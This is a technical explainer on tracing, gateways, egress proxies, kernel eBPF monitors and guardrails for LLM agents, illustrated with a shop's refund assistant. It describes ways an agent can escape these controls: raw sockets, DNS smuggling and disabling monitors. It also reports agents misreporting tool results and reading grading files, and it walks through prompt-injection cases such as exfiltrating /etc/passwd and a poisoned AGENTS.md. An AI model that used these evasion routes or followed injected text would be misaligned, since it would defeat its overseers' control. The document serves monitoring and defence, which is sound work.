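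Traces omit prompts and responses by default. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, instrumentation should capture instructions, inputs and outputs only if the user opts in, because they are often large and are considered sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. In 2010, Dapper similarly stored the names of calls between machines but not their contents.

For the refund assistant, a default trace therefore shows that `issue_refund` ran, when, and for how long, but not the sum of £38. It would also have helped only a little with the query rewriter that turned "broken on arrival" into "arrival". The developers would have found a model call inside `search` that they didn't know about, with suspiciously few output tokens, but to see the rewritten query they would have had to switch on content capture and wait for the mistake to happen again.

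Teams that want the content have two options under the conventions. They can record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules, as in a test system. For production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access rights, and putting a reference to it on the span. Code that uploads the content should run even for traces the system does not keep, because many systems keep only a sample of their traces and would otherwise lose the content of the others.

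The names are not final, as both documents have the status "Development" and their contents have changed repeatedly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists renamed attributes among the changes between versions 1.37 and 1.41. Version 1.36, for example, used `gen_ai.system` for what is now `gen_ai.provider.name`. Libraries that already follow version 1.36 or older should keep their old names by default and use newer ones only when the user sets an environment variable. Two libraries in the same program can therefore both follow the conventions but use different names.

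OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for these conventions in May 2026, and its notice on the old page, *Moved*, directs readers there. According to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, the new repository was also marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

Vendors also add labels of their own. Sentry's guide uses `gen_ai.request` as the operation name for a single model call, though that name is not in OpenTelemetry's list, and mentions that automatic instrumentation may write `gen_ai.chat` instead. The guide's sample query for finding the most expensive users adds up tokens only from spans labelled `gen_ai.request`, so, as written, it would miss calls that Sentry's software had labelled `gen_ai.chat`.

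### Adding faults to a traced system

Code that opens a span before each operation can also deliberately interfere with that operation. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test how a group of agents reacts when something goes wrong. Its tool, llmmas-otel, builds on OpenTelemetry and works with existing agents.

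A developer first marks the important points in the program: the start of a run, its phases, each agent's turns, messages between agents, tool calls and model calls. The tracing tool then records a normal run. For the next run, the developer chooses a fault and where to inject it, without changing the program again. The tracing tool can delay a message, drop it or cut it short. It can make one of the agent's tools appear to be missing, or replace the model's answer with a garbled one. It can also simulate network and rate-limit errors on model calls.

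llmmas-otel gives a faulty operation the same type of span as it would have in a normal run and adds attributes that name the fault and the rule behind it, so an engineer can compare the two traces step by step. It records separate spans for sending and receiving a message between agents, and it can put the trace context into the message itself, which IBM's system does not do. Like any instrumentation that developers place by hand, it records nothing at points they forget to mark.

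Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only delays. They used 30 programming tasks and ran each five times per condition, once without a fault and then with a delay of one second, either in the first model call of the planning phase or in the message from the planning agent to the coding agent. They measured amplification:

amplification = (extra running time of the whole task) ÷ (length of the added delay)

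A value of 1 means that a delay of one second made the task one second longer.

| System | Delayed operation | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo with two agents and two model calls | Model call | 1.053 | 1.036 |
| Demo with two agents and two model calls | Message between agents | 1.295 | 1.390 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

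In ChatDev, a larger system, several agents design, write and test software by talking to one another. On average, one second of delay in its first planning call coincided with 48 extra seconds of running time. According to the study, a small delay can grow as it spreads through many later messages and model calls.

The figures are weak evidence for this. A pause does not change the text that any agent receives, so unless it triggers a time limit somewhere, it is not obvious how one second could become 48. ChatDev's running time also varies without any fault, because the models answer differently each time and longer discussions need more calls. If a few of the delayed runs were long by chance, they would raise the mean far above the median, as in these results. Which delay did more harm also depends on whether the mean or the median is used. Even the demo's extra 0.3 seconds for a delayed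 message may come from normal variation in model response time.

The study reports no comparison between two batches of runs without any delay, which would show how much amplification chance alone produces. The traces could help determine whether the delay really spread. If it did, the later spans should contain more retries or additional calls than normal runs of the same length.

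## How does a gateway bring every model call to one point?

A gateway is a separate service that receives each request, forwards it to a model provider and returns the response. It can therefore log calls from any program in any language, provided the program sends its requests there. Patches and callbacks work only inside the process that loads them, and only on the libraries they cover. Snowflake, which sells a gateway, says its product logs calls from scheduled batch jobs and one-off commands as well as from fully instrumented agents.

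### One request through a gateway

Suppose the shop sends all its model calls through a gateway. When the main loop searches for "broken on arrival", the query rewriter's request takes the following route.

1. The gateway authenticates the request. The request carries a virtual key, which the gateway issued and can cancel, instead of the provider's own key. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, looks for this key in its cache and then in its database.
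2. The key identifies the caller. In the arrangement Sobolik describes, each team, agent or service has its own virtual key and spending limit. LiteLLM also checks rate limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. If the caller has exceeded a limit, the gateway returns an error and the provider never receives the request.
3. An input check reads the prompt. It might replace a card number with asterisks or refuse the request.
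4. The gateway chooses a model. A routing rule maps the name in the request to a particular provider and model, and may name a second one to try if the first fails.
5. The gateway translates the request into that provider's format, adds the real key and sends it.
6. An output check reads the response, which in this case is the single word "arrival".
7. The gateway returns the response to `search` and writes a log entry with the caller, the model and the token counts. If the shop has switched on content capture, the entry also contains both texts.

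With content capture on, the developers who spent a day on the search index would have found the shortened query in this log, even without knowing that `search` contained a model call.

The timing of a check limits what it can do. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* describes checks that run before the model call, alongside it or after the response. A check that runs alongside the call adds less delay, but it can only block. It can't mask a card number, for example, because the prompt is already on its way to the provider.

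A model call can also pass through the gateway without being checked. LiteLLM documents an output check from the security company Lakera that scans the text of responses in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, but not responses in OpenAI's newer Responses format or Anthropic's Messages format. If the router uses Chat Completions and the main loop uses Anthropic's library, the gateway logs both, but the check scans only the router's output. Chat Completions also puts tool calls in a separate field from the text, so a check that scans only the text would miss a call to `issue_refund`.

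Output checks are also hard to combine with streaming, in which the provider sends a response piece by piece. Anthropic warns gateway operators that Claude Code stalls if the gateway holds a response until it is complete. If the gateway passes each piece on immediately, the client may receive the first half of a bad reply before the check has read the rest. Masking can cause errors too, because some Claude Code features need a header and a matching field in the request body, and a gateway that rewrites the body can break that match. Anthropic therefore advises operators to inspect requests without modifying them.

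### Redirecting the client or intercepting its traffic

The simplest way to send requests to a gateway is to change the client's base URL, the web address it uses to reach the provider.

```
client = Provider(
    base_url="https://gateway.shop.example",
    api_key="virtual-key-for-search")
```

Many programs read this address from an environment variable, such as `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` for Claude Code, so the team doesn't have to change their source code. But the variable redirects only the requests that the program's developers set up to use it. Even when it is set, Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly to check whether its fast mode is available and whether web domains are safe. The refund assistant could have the same gap if it uses a third-party library that hard-codes the provider's address.

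Some programs have no base URL setting. For these, a team can use an intercepting proxy, which reads the client's traffic on its way to the provider. Requests to model providers are encrypted with HTTPS, so an ordinary proxy would forward them without being able to read them. Before sending a request, the client asks the server for a certificate and checks that an authority it trusts has signed it. The team therefore creates its own certificate authority and adds it to the client's list of trusted authorities. The proxy can then read a request to Anthropic as follows.

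1. The client asks the proxy for a connection to `api.anthropic.com`.
2. The proxy makes a certificate for that name, signs it with the team's authority and presents it.
3. The client accepts the certificate and encrypts its request with keys it has agreed with the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, logs or checks it, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection.

Coder's *AI Bridge Proxy* describes a product of this kind, which forwards decrypted requests to Coder's gateway. The proxy decrypts only traffic to a list of AI services and supports Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub Copilot. It passes all other traffic through without decrypting it. This keeps an employee's visit to a bank's website private, but the gateway also doesn't log model calls to providers missing from the list.

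Certificates also cause problems. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, the blogger simedw describes a production system built with mitmproxy, an open-source intercepting proxy. Different programming languages look for trusted certificate authorities in different places, so the system sets five environment variables that all point to the same file. If one is missing, some client will report a certificate error. Switching off certificate checking is a tempting fix, and simedw remarks that agents are "very good at finding tempting fixes". Some programs also use certificate pinning, accepting only particular certificates, and may reject the proxy however carefully the team sets it up.

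Setting a base URL avoids all of this because the client connects to the gateway under the gateway's own name. Coder recommends interception for tools that can't change their base URL.

### From convention to enforcement

A base URL and a proxy address are only settings. Most software uses them, but simedw demonstrates that a few lines of Python can bypass both by opening a raw network connection and sending data anywhere. An agent that runs commands can write those lines itself. To force every model call through the gateway, the team has to keep the provider's keys there and block all other outbound connections at the network level.

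In simedw's system, the agent receives a placeholder key, because some libraries won't start without one. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key as each request goes out. Each run also has a token, which the proxy uses to identify which customer the run belongs to and which models and domains it may use. The agent can read this token, so the system depends on it expiring soon.

Setting up the network took three attempts. The first used environment variables, which the raw connection ignored. The second put the agent on an internal Docker network where only the proxy container had an outside connection, but this left several smaller routes open.

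- The agent could still look up domain names, and a program can smuggle data out in the names it looks up.
- It could reach services on the host machine and on any other port of the proxy's container.
- It might use IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, which firewall rules for IPv4 don't cover.

The third attempt added firewall rules that let the agent connect only to the proxy's address and port. The agent can no longer look up hostnames, so the proxy does this for it. The proxy refuses any hostname that resolves to a private address, such as the one where a program on an Amazon cloud server can obtain the server's credentials.

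Each measure leaves something open without the other.

| | Network open | Network allows only the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds the provider's key** | Any call site can call the provider directly on the shop's account | The agent's calls go through the gateway, but a copy of the key works from any other machine |
| **Only the gateway holds the key** | Direct calls on the shop's account fail, but calls with another key or to another provider succeed | Every call to an outside model goes through the gateway |

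For example, the nightly script may run on an older server outside the firewall. If the script has the provider's key, it can grade conversations without appearing in the gateway's log. If the shop moves the key to the gateway but leaves the network open, a programmer in a hurry can paste in a personal key, and those calls won't appear in the log either.

A firewall can't replace the gateway, because a rule that permits connections to `api.anthropic.com` permits every model, operation and key, including an attacker's key. simedw notes that even with both in place, data can still leave through any destination the proxy's rules allow.

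Some clients can enforce the route themselves. Anthropic offers administrators a setting, `allowedProviders`, that makes Claude Code block any session not directed to the approved gateway. This prevents developers from connecting Claude Code directly to Anthropic, but it doesn't affect scripts they run separately.

Organisations may underestimate how much they miss when using the gateway is voluntary. Snowflake reports that when it first compared its telemetry with its providers' bills, it could not attribute nearly 50% of the spending to individual engineers. The company uses this figure to promote its gateway and gives few details, but any organisation can make the same comparison with its own bills.

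Keeping the keys in one place also makes the gateway a target. Two releases of LiteLLM contained malware that stole credentials, according to Anthropic's *LLM gateway configuration*.

### The Inspect bridge

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, a framework for evaluating models and agents. Evaluators often want to run somebody else's agent, such as Claude Code, with a model they choose, and to record every model call. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes a gateway for this.

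The agent runs in a sandbox alongside a small proxy. The evaluator sets the agent's base URL to the proxy's address, `http://localhost:13131`, with a slightly different ending for each provider. The proxy accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and relays them to Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox. Inspect calls the model under evaluation, records the call and sends the answer back. The model's API keys stay outside the sandbox with Inspect.

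An agent may ask for several models by name, so the bridge needs a rule for each request.

| Name in the request | Model that answers |
|---|---|
| A name the evaluator has mapped to a model, in a list or with a function | The model the evaluator chose |
| `inspect`, or the evaluated model's own name | The evaluated model |
| Any other name | The evaluated model; Inspect logs a warning the first time and records the requested name with each call |

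The last row covers calls that the evaluator didn't know about. Claude Code, for example, makes background calls to a smaller model, and an evaluator who had replaced only the main model might never notice them without the bridge. The bridge makes these calls appear in the record, and the warning gives the exact name to map if a different model should answer them.

The warning gives the model name but not the call site. If the refund assistant's router and query rewriter both call the same small model, the evaluator gets one warning for both. The summariser produces no warning until a conversation is long enough for the summariser to run.

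The routing also changes the agent. Unless the evaluator maps the names, the evaluated model also does the small model's work, which may make the agent slower, more expensive or more capable than in normal use. By default, the bridge also discards settings such as the temperature and the maximum response length, because the agent's developers chose them for a different model. An evaluator who wants to test the agent as its users know it has to map the names and restore the settings by hand. UK AISI cautions that the agent can call any mapped model, so an evaluator should not map a name to the model that grades the agent.

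The bridge also withholds tools that run on the provider's computers, such as web search, page fetching and code execution. An agent requests such a tool in a model call, and the provider runs it. Without this restriction, an agent could reach the web from a sandbox that has no network connection, because the request leaves by the one permitted route. A firewall like simedw's would not stop this, since it can't read the contents of a permitted connection. An image URL in a request raises the same problem, because something outside the sandbox would have to fetch the image, so the bridge accepts only images included in the request itself.

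Evaluators can allow these tools one at a time. When the bridge withholds one, it logs a warning. Without the warning, the record would look the same as if the model could have searched but didn't. Most of the ready-made agents in Inspect SWE, a companion package, allow web search by default, so an evaluator who wants a sealed sandbox should check this setting.

### What a request leaves out

A gateway receives the text of a request but no record of which line of code sent it. The query rewriter's request contains an instruction to improve a search query and the words "broken on arrival", but it doesn't mention the function's name, the customer or order 4471.

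The shop could give each of the seven call sites its own virtual key. The log would then show whether a call came from the rewriter or the router, but not which customer it was for or, with a shared helper like the summariser, which part of the code invoked the helper. The client has to supply that information.

Claude Code sends a session identifier in a header of each request, and a request from a sub-agent also has a header identifying that sub-agent. If another agent started the sub-agent, a third header identifies the parent. A gateway can use these identifiers to add up the cost of each sub-agent without reading any prompts. Anthropic warns against treating the agent identifiers as user identities, because Claude Code generates a new one each time it starts a sub-agent.

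The Inspect bridge has labels for requests from the top-level agent, from sub-agents and from internal machinery such as compaction. If the software that runs the agent doesn't supply these labels, every request is labelled "unknown", and Inspect's standard test for the top-level agent deliberately treats "unknown" requests as coming from that agent. An evaluator's code meant to interrupt only the top-level agent would then interrupt its sub-agents too. By default, any process in the sandbox can also call the bridge, and Inspect can't distinguish these processes from the agent.

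Actions are harder to observe than model calls, but a gateway receives each tool call that the model proposes and can block it. Inspect, for example, can review the tool calls in a response before the agent receives it. If a reviewer rejects a call, Inspect returns it to the model with an explanation, the model writes a new response, and the agent receives only the replacement. The shop could use this to refuse a £60 refund before the harness reads the request for it.

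Such a review covers the proposed call, not its effects. If a model response contains a call to run `close_ticket.py`, the reviewer sees the command but not what the script does once it starts. The gateway also can't review a refund that the fraud-checking sub-agent's ordinary code issues directly, because no tool call appears in any response.

The result of a tool call reaches the gateway only when the harness reports it in the next model request. UK AISI warns that an agent can misreport its tool results and message history. For a reliable record, it recommends agents whose tools Inspect runs itself. Claude Code can send a header with the names and durations of recent tool calls, but this header is also self-reported, and Claude Code omits it by default when requests go through a gateway.

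The harness's report can be wrong even if nobody is dishonest. If the payment provider sends the £38 refund but its confirmation never arrives, the harness reports to the model that the refund failed, and the gateway logs that incorrect report.

### The end-to-end argument

Computer network designers faced the same difficulty. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions can be complete and correct only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. The network may provide a partial version to improve performance, but the applications still have to implement the full function.

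The main example is copying a file from one computer to another. A network can check that each packet arrives undamaged, but the file can also be damaged on a disk, in memory or by a bug in a program. The receiving application therefore has to read the copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send it to the first computer. The application there compares it with the checksum of the original. With this check in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

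A case at MIT showed the danger of relying on the network. Gateways there were computers that passed packets between several local networks. The system checked each packet as it travelled between gateways, but not while it was stored inside one. One faulty gateway swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers who believed the network was reliable repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through it, and the owners of the damaged files had to correct them by hand from old listings.

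The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was of little use to applications. They needed confirmation that the receiving computer had acted on the message, and only the application there could provide it. A model gateway can likewise confirm that it delivered the refund assistant's request for `issue_refund` to the harness, but only the payment provider can confirm the payment.

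Duplicate messages are the other example. A network can discard extra copies that it created itself, but if an application gets no answer and repeats its request, the network treats the repeat as a new message. Similarly, when the kettle's refund appears to have failed, the model may request it again, and the gateway receives two valid tool calls for £38. A rule against two equal refunds within an hour would stop the second, but it would also stop a legitimate refund for another customer's kettle. The refund function can handle both cases correctly because it can check whether the shop has already refunded order 4471.

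The Inspect bridge strictly limits repeated tool calls but doesn't solve this problem. An evaluator can have Inspect run some tools outside the sandbox on the agent's behalf. By default, each call the model proposes to one of these tools permits one execution, with exactly the approved arguments. If the agent loses the connection and sends the same call again, Inspect refuses it. UK AISI expects the agent to report the error to the model so that the model can propose the call again, which permits a new execution. If the first execution had already moved the money, the tool itself would have to detect the repeat.

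The end-to-end argument is weaker against checks that need no knowledge of the application. A gateway can verify a key, enforce a budget or find a card number without knowing what a refund is. Saltzer and colleagues also accept that a network may need to encrypt all traffic automatically, even where applications have their own encryption, so that a misbehaving user or program can't send out readable information. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a customer's message is such a program, and a check inside it may fail along with it. The shop therefore has reason to put the duplicate check in the refund function and to control outbound connections from outside the agent.

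Companies that sell gateways also reply that the application can supply its own context. Databricks' *Monitor all AI activity using the unified trace table* explains that if an application sends the `traceparent` header with its requests, the gateway's spans can join the application's trace. The application can also send its own spans to the same table. Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source product, joins traces in a similar way. In the refund assistant, the gateway's span for the query rewriter would then appear under the application's span for `search`, in the same trace as the customer's message.

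This supplies much of the missing context, with some gaps. Databricks doesn't guarantee that every span reaches the table, and recommends its separate audit logs as the official record for compliance. The feature that links traces is still in beta, and the gateway doesn't pass the trace context on to the model provider. Databricks attributes each span from an application to the owner of the access token sent with it and ignores any user name inside the span. This prevents an application from writing entries under another's name, but not from recording its own work incorrectly.

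Merged traces are less useful for guardrails, because a tracing library normally sends a span only after the operation has ended. When the query rewriter's request reaches the gateway, `search` is still running and its span hasn't arrived. A check at that moment can use only the request and whatever the gateway has already stored. The shop could add the customer's number to every request as a header, and the gateway could then count proposed refunds for each customer, though the count would be wrong if the code filled in the header incorrectly.

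## What can the operating system and the model provider see?

A team can also observe an agent without changing its code or redirecting its requests. The operating system opens files, starts programs and makes network connections for the agent, and the model provider's servers receive every call to the provider's models. Software at either point can record this activity.

### The semantic gap

Suppose the refund assistant runs `close_ticket.py`, the script from the gateway example, and the script also opens a file of customer addresses and sends the contents to an outside server. The model's response contains only the command and a sentence about closing the customer's ticket. The operating system opens the file and sends the data, so it has the file name and the network address, but no information about the ticket.

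*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. A prompt shows only intent, meaning what the text asks for or proposes, and a system call (a program's request to the operating system) shows only effect. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to tidy up some code, and a hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent insert a backdoor. An application's log would contain a successful "execute script" tool call and a system monitor would record a shell writing to a file, but neither entry would look suspicious by itself.

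### Probes in the kernel

In Linux, a program has to ask the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, to open a file (`openat2`), make a network connection (`connect`) or start another program (`execve`). These requests are called system calls. eBPF lets developers attach small programs, called probes here, to system calls and to functions in ordinary programs and libraries. Linux has supported eBPF since 2014, according to *ProfInfer* (2026), which uses it to measure how language models run.

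A faulty program inside the kernel could crash the whole machine, so a component called the verifier analyses each probe before it runs. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier rejects a probe unless it can establish, among other things, that the probe's control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid. A monitoring probe only copies data, so it can't use up a response that the agent still needs, the way Willison's first HTTPX hook did.

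AgentSight, an open-source monitor released in August 2025, uses eBPF to observe both sides of the semantic gap. It would work as follows with `close_ticket.py`.

1. The model's response arrives encrypted. The agent's process decrypts it with `SSL_read`, a function in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, and a probe on that function copies the readable text. A probe on `SSL_write` copies each request before encryption.
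2. The harness starts the script. Another probe records the new process and its parent, and AgentSight adds it to a tree of the agent's descendants.
3. The script opens the address file and contacts the outside server. Probes on `openat2` and `connect` record both events. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the tree.
4. A program outside the kernel links the events to the model's response. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event followed the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, web address or command from the response reappears in a system call.
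5. A second language model reads the combined record with instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Because the probes read text before the agent encrypts it or after the agent decrypts it, the shop doesn't need its own base URL or certificate authority. A third-party library with a hard-coded provider address may skip the gateway, but that doesn't hide its calls from the probes. AgentSight only records, but other tools use kernel hooks to block operations.

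Zheng and colleagues claim that their three signals definitively establish cause and effect, but they also call the linking heuristic, which is more accurate. The refund assistant's own tools are functions inside the harness and run in the same process, so `search` and `issue_refund` can't be told apart in the process tree. If that process is serving ten customers, several model responses may arrive within the same half-second. The order number would distinguish them, but a `connect` call contains only a network address.

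### What AgentSight found in tests

Zheng and colleagues describe three test cases. In the first, they told a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's README file directed the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read the system file `/etc/passwd` and send it to a collection server as a supposed build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal.

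In the second case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the same wrong arguments. AgentSight's second model identified the loop, but an ordinary tracing library could also have recorded it, since every step was a model call or a tool call. The third case, in which six coding agents worked on one repository, required system events. The 3,153 merged events showed some agents waiting and retrying because others had locked the files they needed.

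These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report no rate of false alarms or wrong links. The second model is also open to attack, because it reads text that an attacker may have written. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to avoid model-based judges. Its monitor runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every process. It then checks the system calls against fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. The general rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs.

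Bühler and colleagues also used these records to examine agents that had passed their tests. They ran Codex three times on each of 77 tasks. Among the tasks where all three runs passed, 18% of cases included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent had read the files used to grade it. Fixed rules work well for actions that are prohibited whatever the prompt says. They are less useful for refunds, because a justified refund and a fraudulent one can produce the same system calls.

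### Actions that happen later

An agent can write a file that another program runs an hour later, after the agent has stopped. That program is not a descendant process of the agent, and the delay is far longer than AgentSight's window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with a label that stays attached to the file.

AgentLoupe recognises prompts by searching for keywords near the start of a message, because a probe has only 512 bytes of stack memory. It gives each new prompt a number and attaches the number to the thread that sent the prompt. If the thread writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the number with the file and passes it to any process that later opens the file. The number can also pass through network connections in the same way.

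Bao and colleagues tested this on two attacks. In one, an agent added an hourly job to the system's scheduler that gave an attacker a command line on the machine. In the other, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe traced both attacks back to the model call responsible. Bao and colleagues conclude from AgentSight's design that it would have missed these links, but they leave a direct comparison for future work.

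Labels can also spread too far, since a process that reads one marked file may then write hundreds of others. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new number with each independent prompt and linking it to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not measured how many labels are wrong or missing. Agent-Warden, the monitor built by Cui and colleagues, tracks files in a similar way but does not read model traffic. It deliberately overestimates by marking a parent process whenever a marked child process ends, so that brief helper programs do not interrupt the tracking.

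### Overhead and blind spots

Zheng and colleagues measured how much longer Claude Code took to finish three tasks with AgentSight running, using three runs per condition. Bao and colleagues repeated the comparison with similar tasks, a newer version of Claude Code and five runs.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
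| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's advertised overhead of less than 3% is the average of the first column, and two of its three tasks exceeded it. With so few runs, the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, Bao and colleagues found that compilation finished 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe running and its label tracking turned off than with no monitor. Cui and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.2–3.5% for Agent-Warden on other workloads. All these overheads are small compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model.

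Installation may be a bigger obstacle. According to the *AgentSight* documentation from eunomia-bpf, the project that maintains the tool, the probes need administrator rights, though the agent can still run as an ordinary user. Some programs, including Claude Code, contain their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the right functions inside the program. It can't trace the code editor Cursor through eBPF, partly because Cursor's traffic isn't in JSON. Instead, it reads Cursor's session files, so it again depends on what the program records.

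Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they monitor tamper-proof. Cui and colleagues are more careful and assume that the kernel and the program that loads the probes remain trusted. An agent with administrator rights could switch the monitor off. The monitor also covers only one machine, so if the payments team moves the fraud-checking sub-agent to its own server, that server needs its own monitor.

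### What reaches the provider

The model provider receives every request sent to its models, whether it comes from the main loop, a forgotten library or someone using a stolen key. If the refund assistant's main loop and query rewriter use one provider's models and its router uses another's, each provider receives only some of the assistant's requests.

| Event | Monitor on the shop's server | Main loop's provider |
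|---|---|---|
| The router classifies a message | Request and response | Nothing |
| The query rewriter shortens a query | Request and response | Request and response |
| The main loop's model asks for `issue_refund` | The response | The response |
| `issue_refund` contacts the payment provider | The connection | Nothing |
| The payment provider moves £38 | At most its reply to the shop | What the harness reports in the next model call |
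| A programmer uses the shop's key on a laptop | Nothing | Request and response |

The provider can directly observe its own hosted tools, such as web search, but not the shop's local code. If the shop ran an open model on its own hardware, no provider would receive the calls.

A provider can also compare requests from many customers, which the shop's own gateway can't do. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) lists risks that may become visible only across several interactions. They include people who repeatedly probe OpenAI's safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.

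### Safety classifiers and retention

Providers run classifiers, which are automated checks for harmful use. Anthropic applies some of them to all traffic in real time, and also uses automated systems to assess the data it retains. These checks enforce the provider's usage policy, so they may miss a request that only breaks a business's own rules. For example, a £38 refund for an order that never existed breaks the shop's rules, but the request may not look harmful to the provider. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of its guardrails, and that businesses still need their own for anything they want to detect or prevent.

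A model provider may also receive a call without monitoring it. Even OpenAI, which runs its own models, extends monitoring workload by workload. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states the goal of covering all workloads in which the model is connected to tools.

A classifier needs access to earlier requests to find patterns across them. Zero data retention (ZDR) terms restrict that access because the provider agrees not to keep prompts and responses after processing them, but checks on individual requests continue. The terms below come from the two companies' documentation as of late November 2026.

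| Terms | What happens to prompts and responses |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI may keep them in abuse-monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, ZDR | OpenAI leaves them out of these logs, except for images that may show child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | For customers it has notified, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable and Mythos models | Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days, and automated systems review them |
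| Anthropic, temporary ZDR for Fable models | Anthropic does not retain them, but its real-time classifiers still run |

Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies the 30-day retention period on the grounds that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) option is for eligible customers' internal business applications, so it may not cover an assistant that talks to shoppers. Anthropic plans to replace this option with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

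ZDR can also remove a record that developers rely on. OpenAI's Responses interface normally stores each response for at least 30 days. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats the storage setting as off, even if the program turns it on. Developers who used these stored responses as their log would have to keep their own. Some other features, such as file uploads and stored conversations, can still retain data under ZDR.

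### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026 as a way to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. Prompts and responses stay in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert. The customer can then investigate in its own systems and decide whether to share any content, for example to appeal against a restriction.

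OpenAI planned to begin the roll-out in September. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, gives the date as 22 September. OpenAI's documentation now includes a version called Private Retention, in which OpenAI stores the content itself in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. OpenAI reserves the right to replace ordinary ZDR with Private Retention for particular models and customers, with written notice.

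Snowflake, which helped design PSP, says in *Cortex AI Gateway* that its own detection engine takes in OpenAI's safety signals so that a customer's security team can look at the riskiest activity first. An alert about the refund assistant could prompt the team to check the gateway's log and the refund records for the same period.

The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), describes PSP as abuse detection and says it does not give a business a forensic record. He argues that zero retention leaves the business to do the investigating. If the shop's harness has not recorded which customer and call site each request served, even a full alert may not lead its engineers to the refund in question.

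## At which steps of an agent's run can a guardrail act?

A provider's alert may reach the shop after the refund has gone out. A guardrail in the harness can act sooner, at any of seven steps in a run. Checks at the first steps can still prevent everything but have little information to work with, while checks at the last steps have nearly all of it but run after the refund has gone out.

### From the customer's message to the reply

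The first place a guardrail can act is on the customer's message, before the agent has done anything, so blocking here prevents every later model call and action. A check at this step can catch a pasted card number or a request unrelated to the shop. It can't distinguish an honest refund request from a dishonest one, because both may use the same words. It can also miss messages. An example filter in *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for the agent framework LangChain, looks for banned words only in the first message of a conversation, so a customer could use them in her second.

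Next, the harness assembles the prompt. A check at this point reads everything the model is about to receive, including summaries and earlier tool results, and can change the text or stop the model call. It finds a card number that entered the conversation through `read_order`, which a check on the customer's message would miss. The agreement that the summariser dropped is harder to catch, because the check would have to compare the summary with the original history.

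When the model responds, a check can read the text and any tool calls before the harness acts on them. A check at the query rewriter would have caught the search for "arrival" by comparing the new query with the original. Because "broken" was missing from the new query, the check would have passed the original to `search` instead. A check on the main loop's responses can't do this, because they don't include the rewriter's response.

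A check on the proposed tool call runs just before the function starts, after any repair call. It reads the function's name and final arguments, and can compare the refund amount with the price of order 4471. No later check in the harness can prevent the refund.

After a tool returns, a check can only keep the result from the model. Suppose a customer wrote in the delivery notes of her order that the shop had approved all her future refunds. `read_order` returns the note with the rest of the order, and a check on the result can remove the note before it reaches the main loop's model, which might otherwise act on it. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the instruction arrives through a tool.

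A guardrail can also check the messages sent to and from a sub-agent. A check on the message to the fraud-checking sub-agent can stop it from starting without a customer number and looking through the wrong orders. A check on the reply can make `issue_refund` wait for a person if the sub-agent's opinion is "probably fraud", provided the sub-agent gives that opinion in a form that code can read, such as a yes-or-no field.

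A check on the final answer can only stop the customer from reading it. It can catch promises the shop can't keep and messages that announce a refund when the payment failed. It has to run after every change to the text, including the translation into French.

### How frameworks attach the checks

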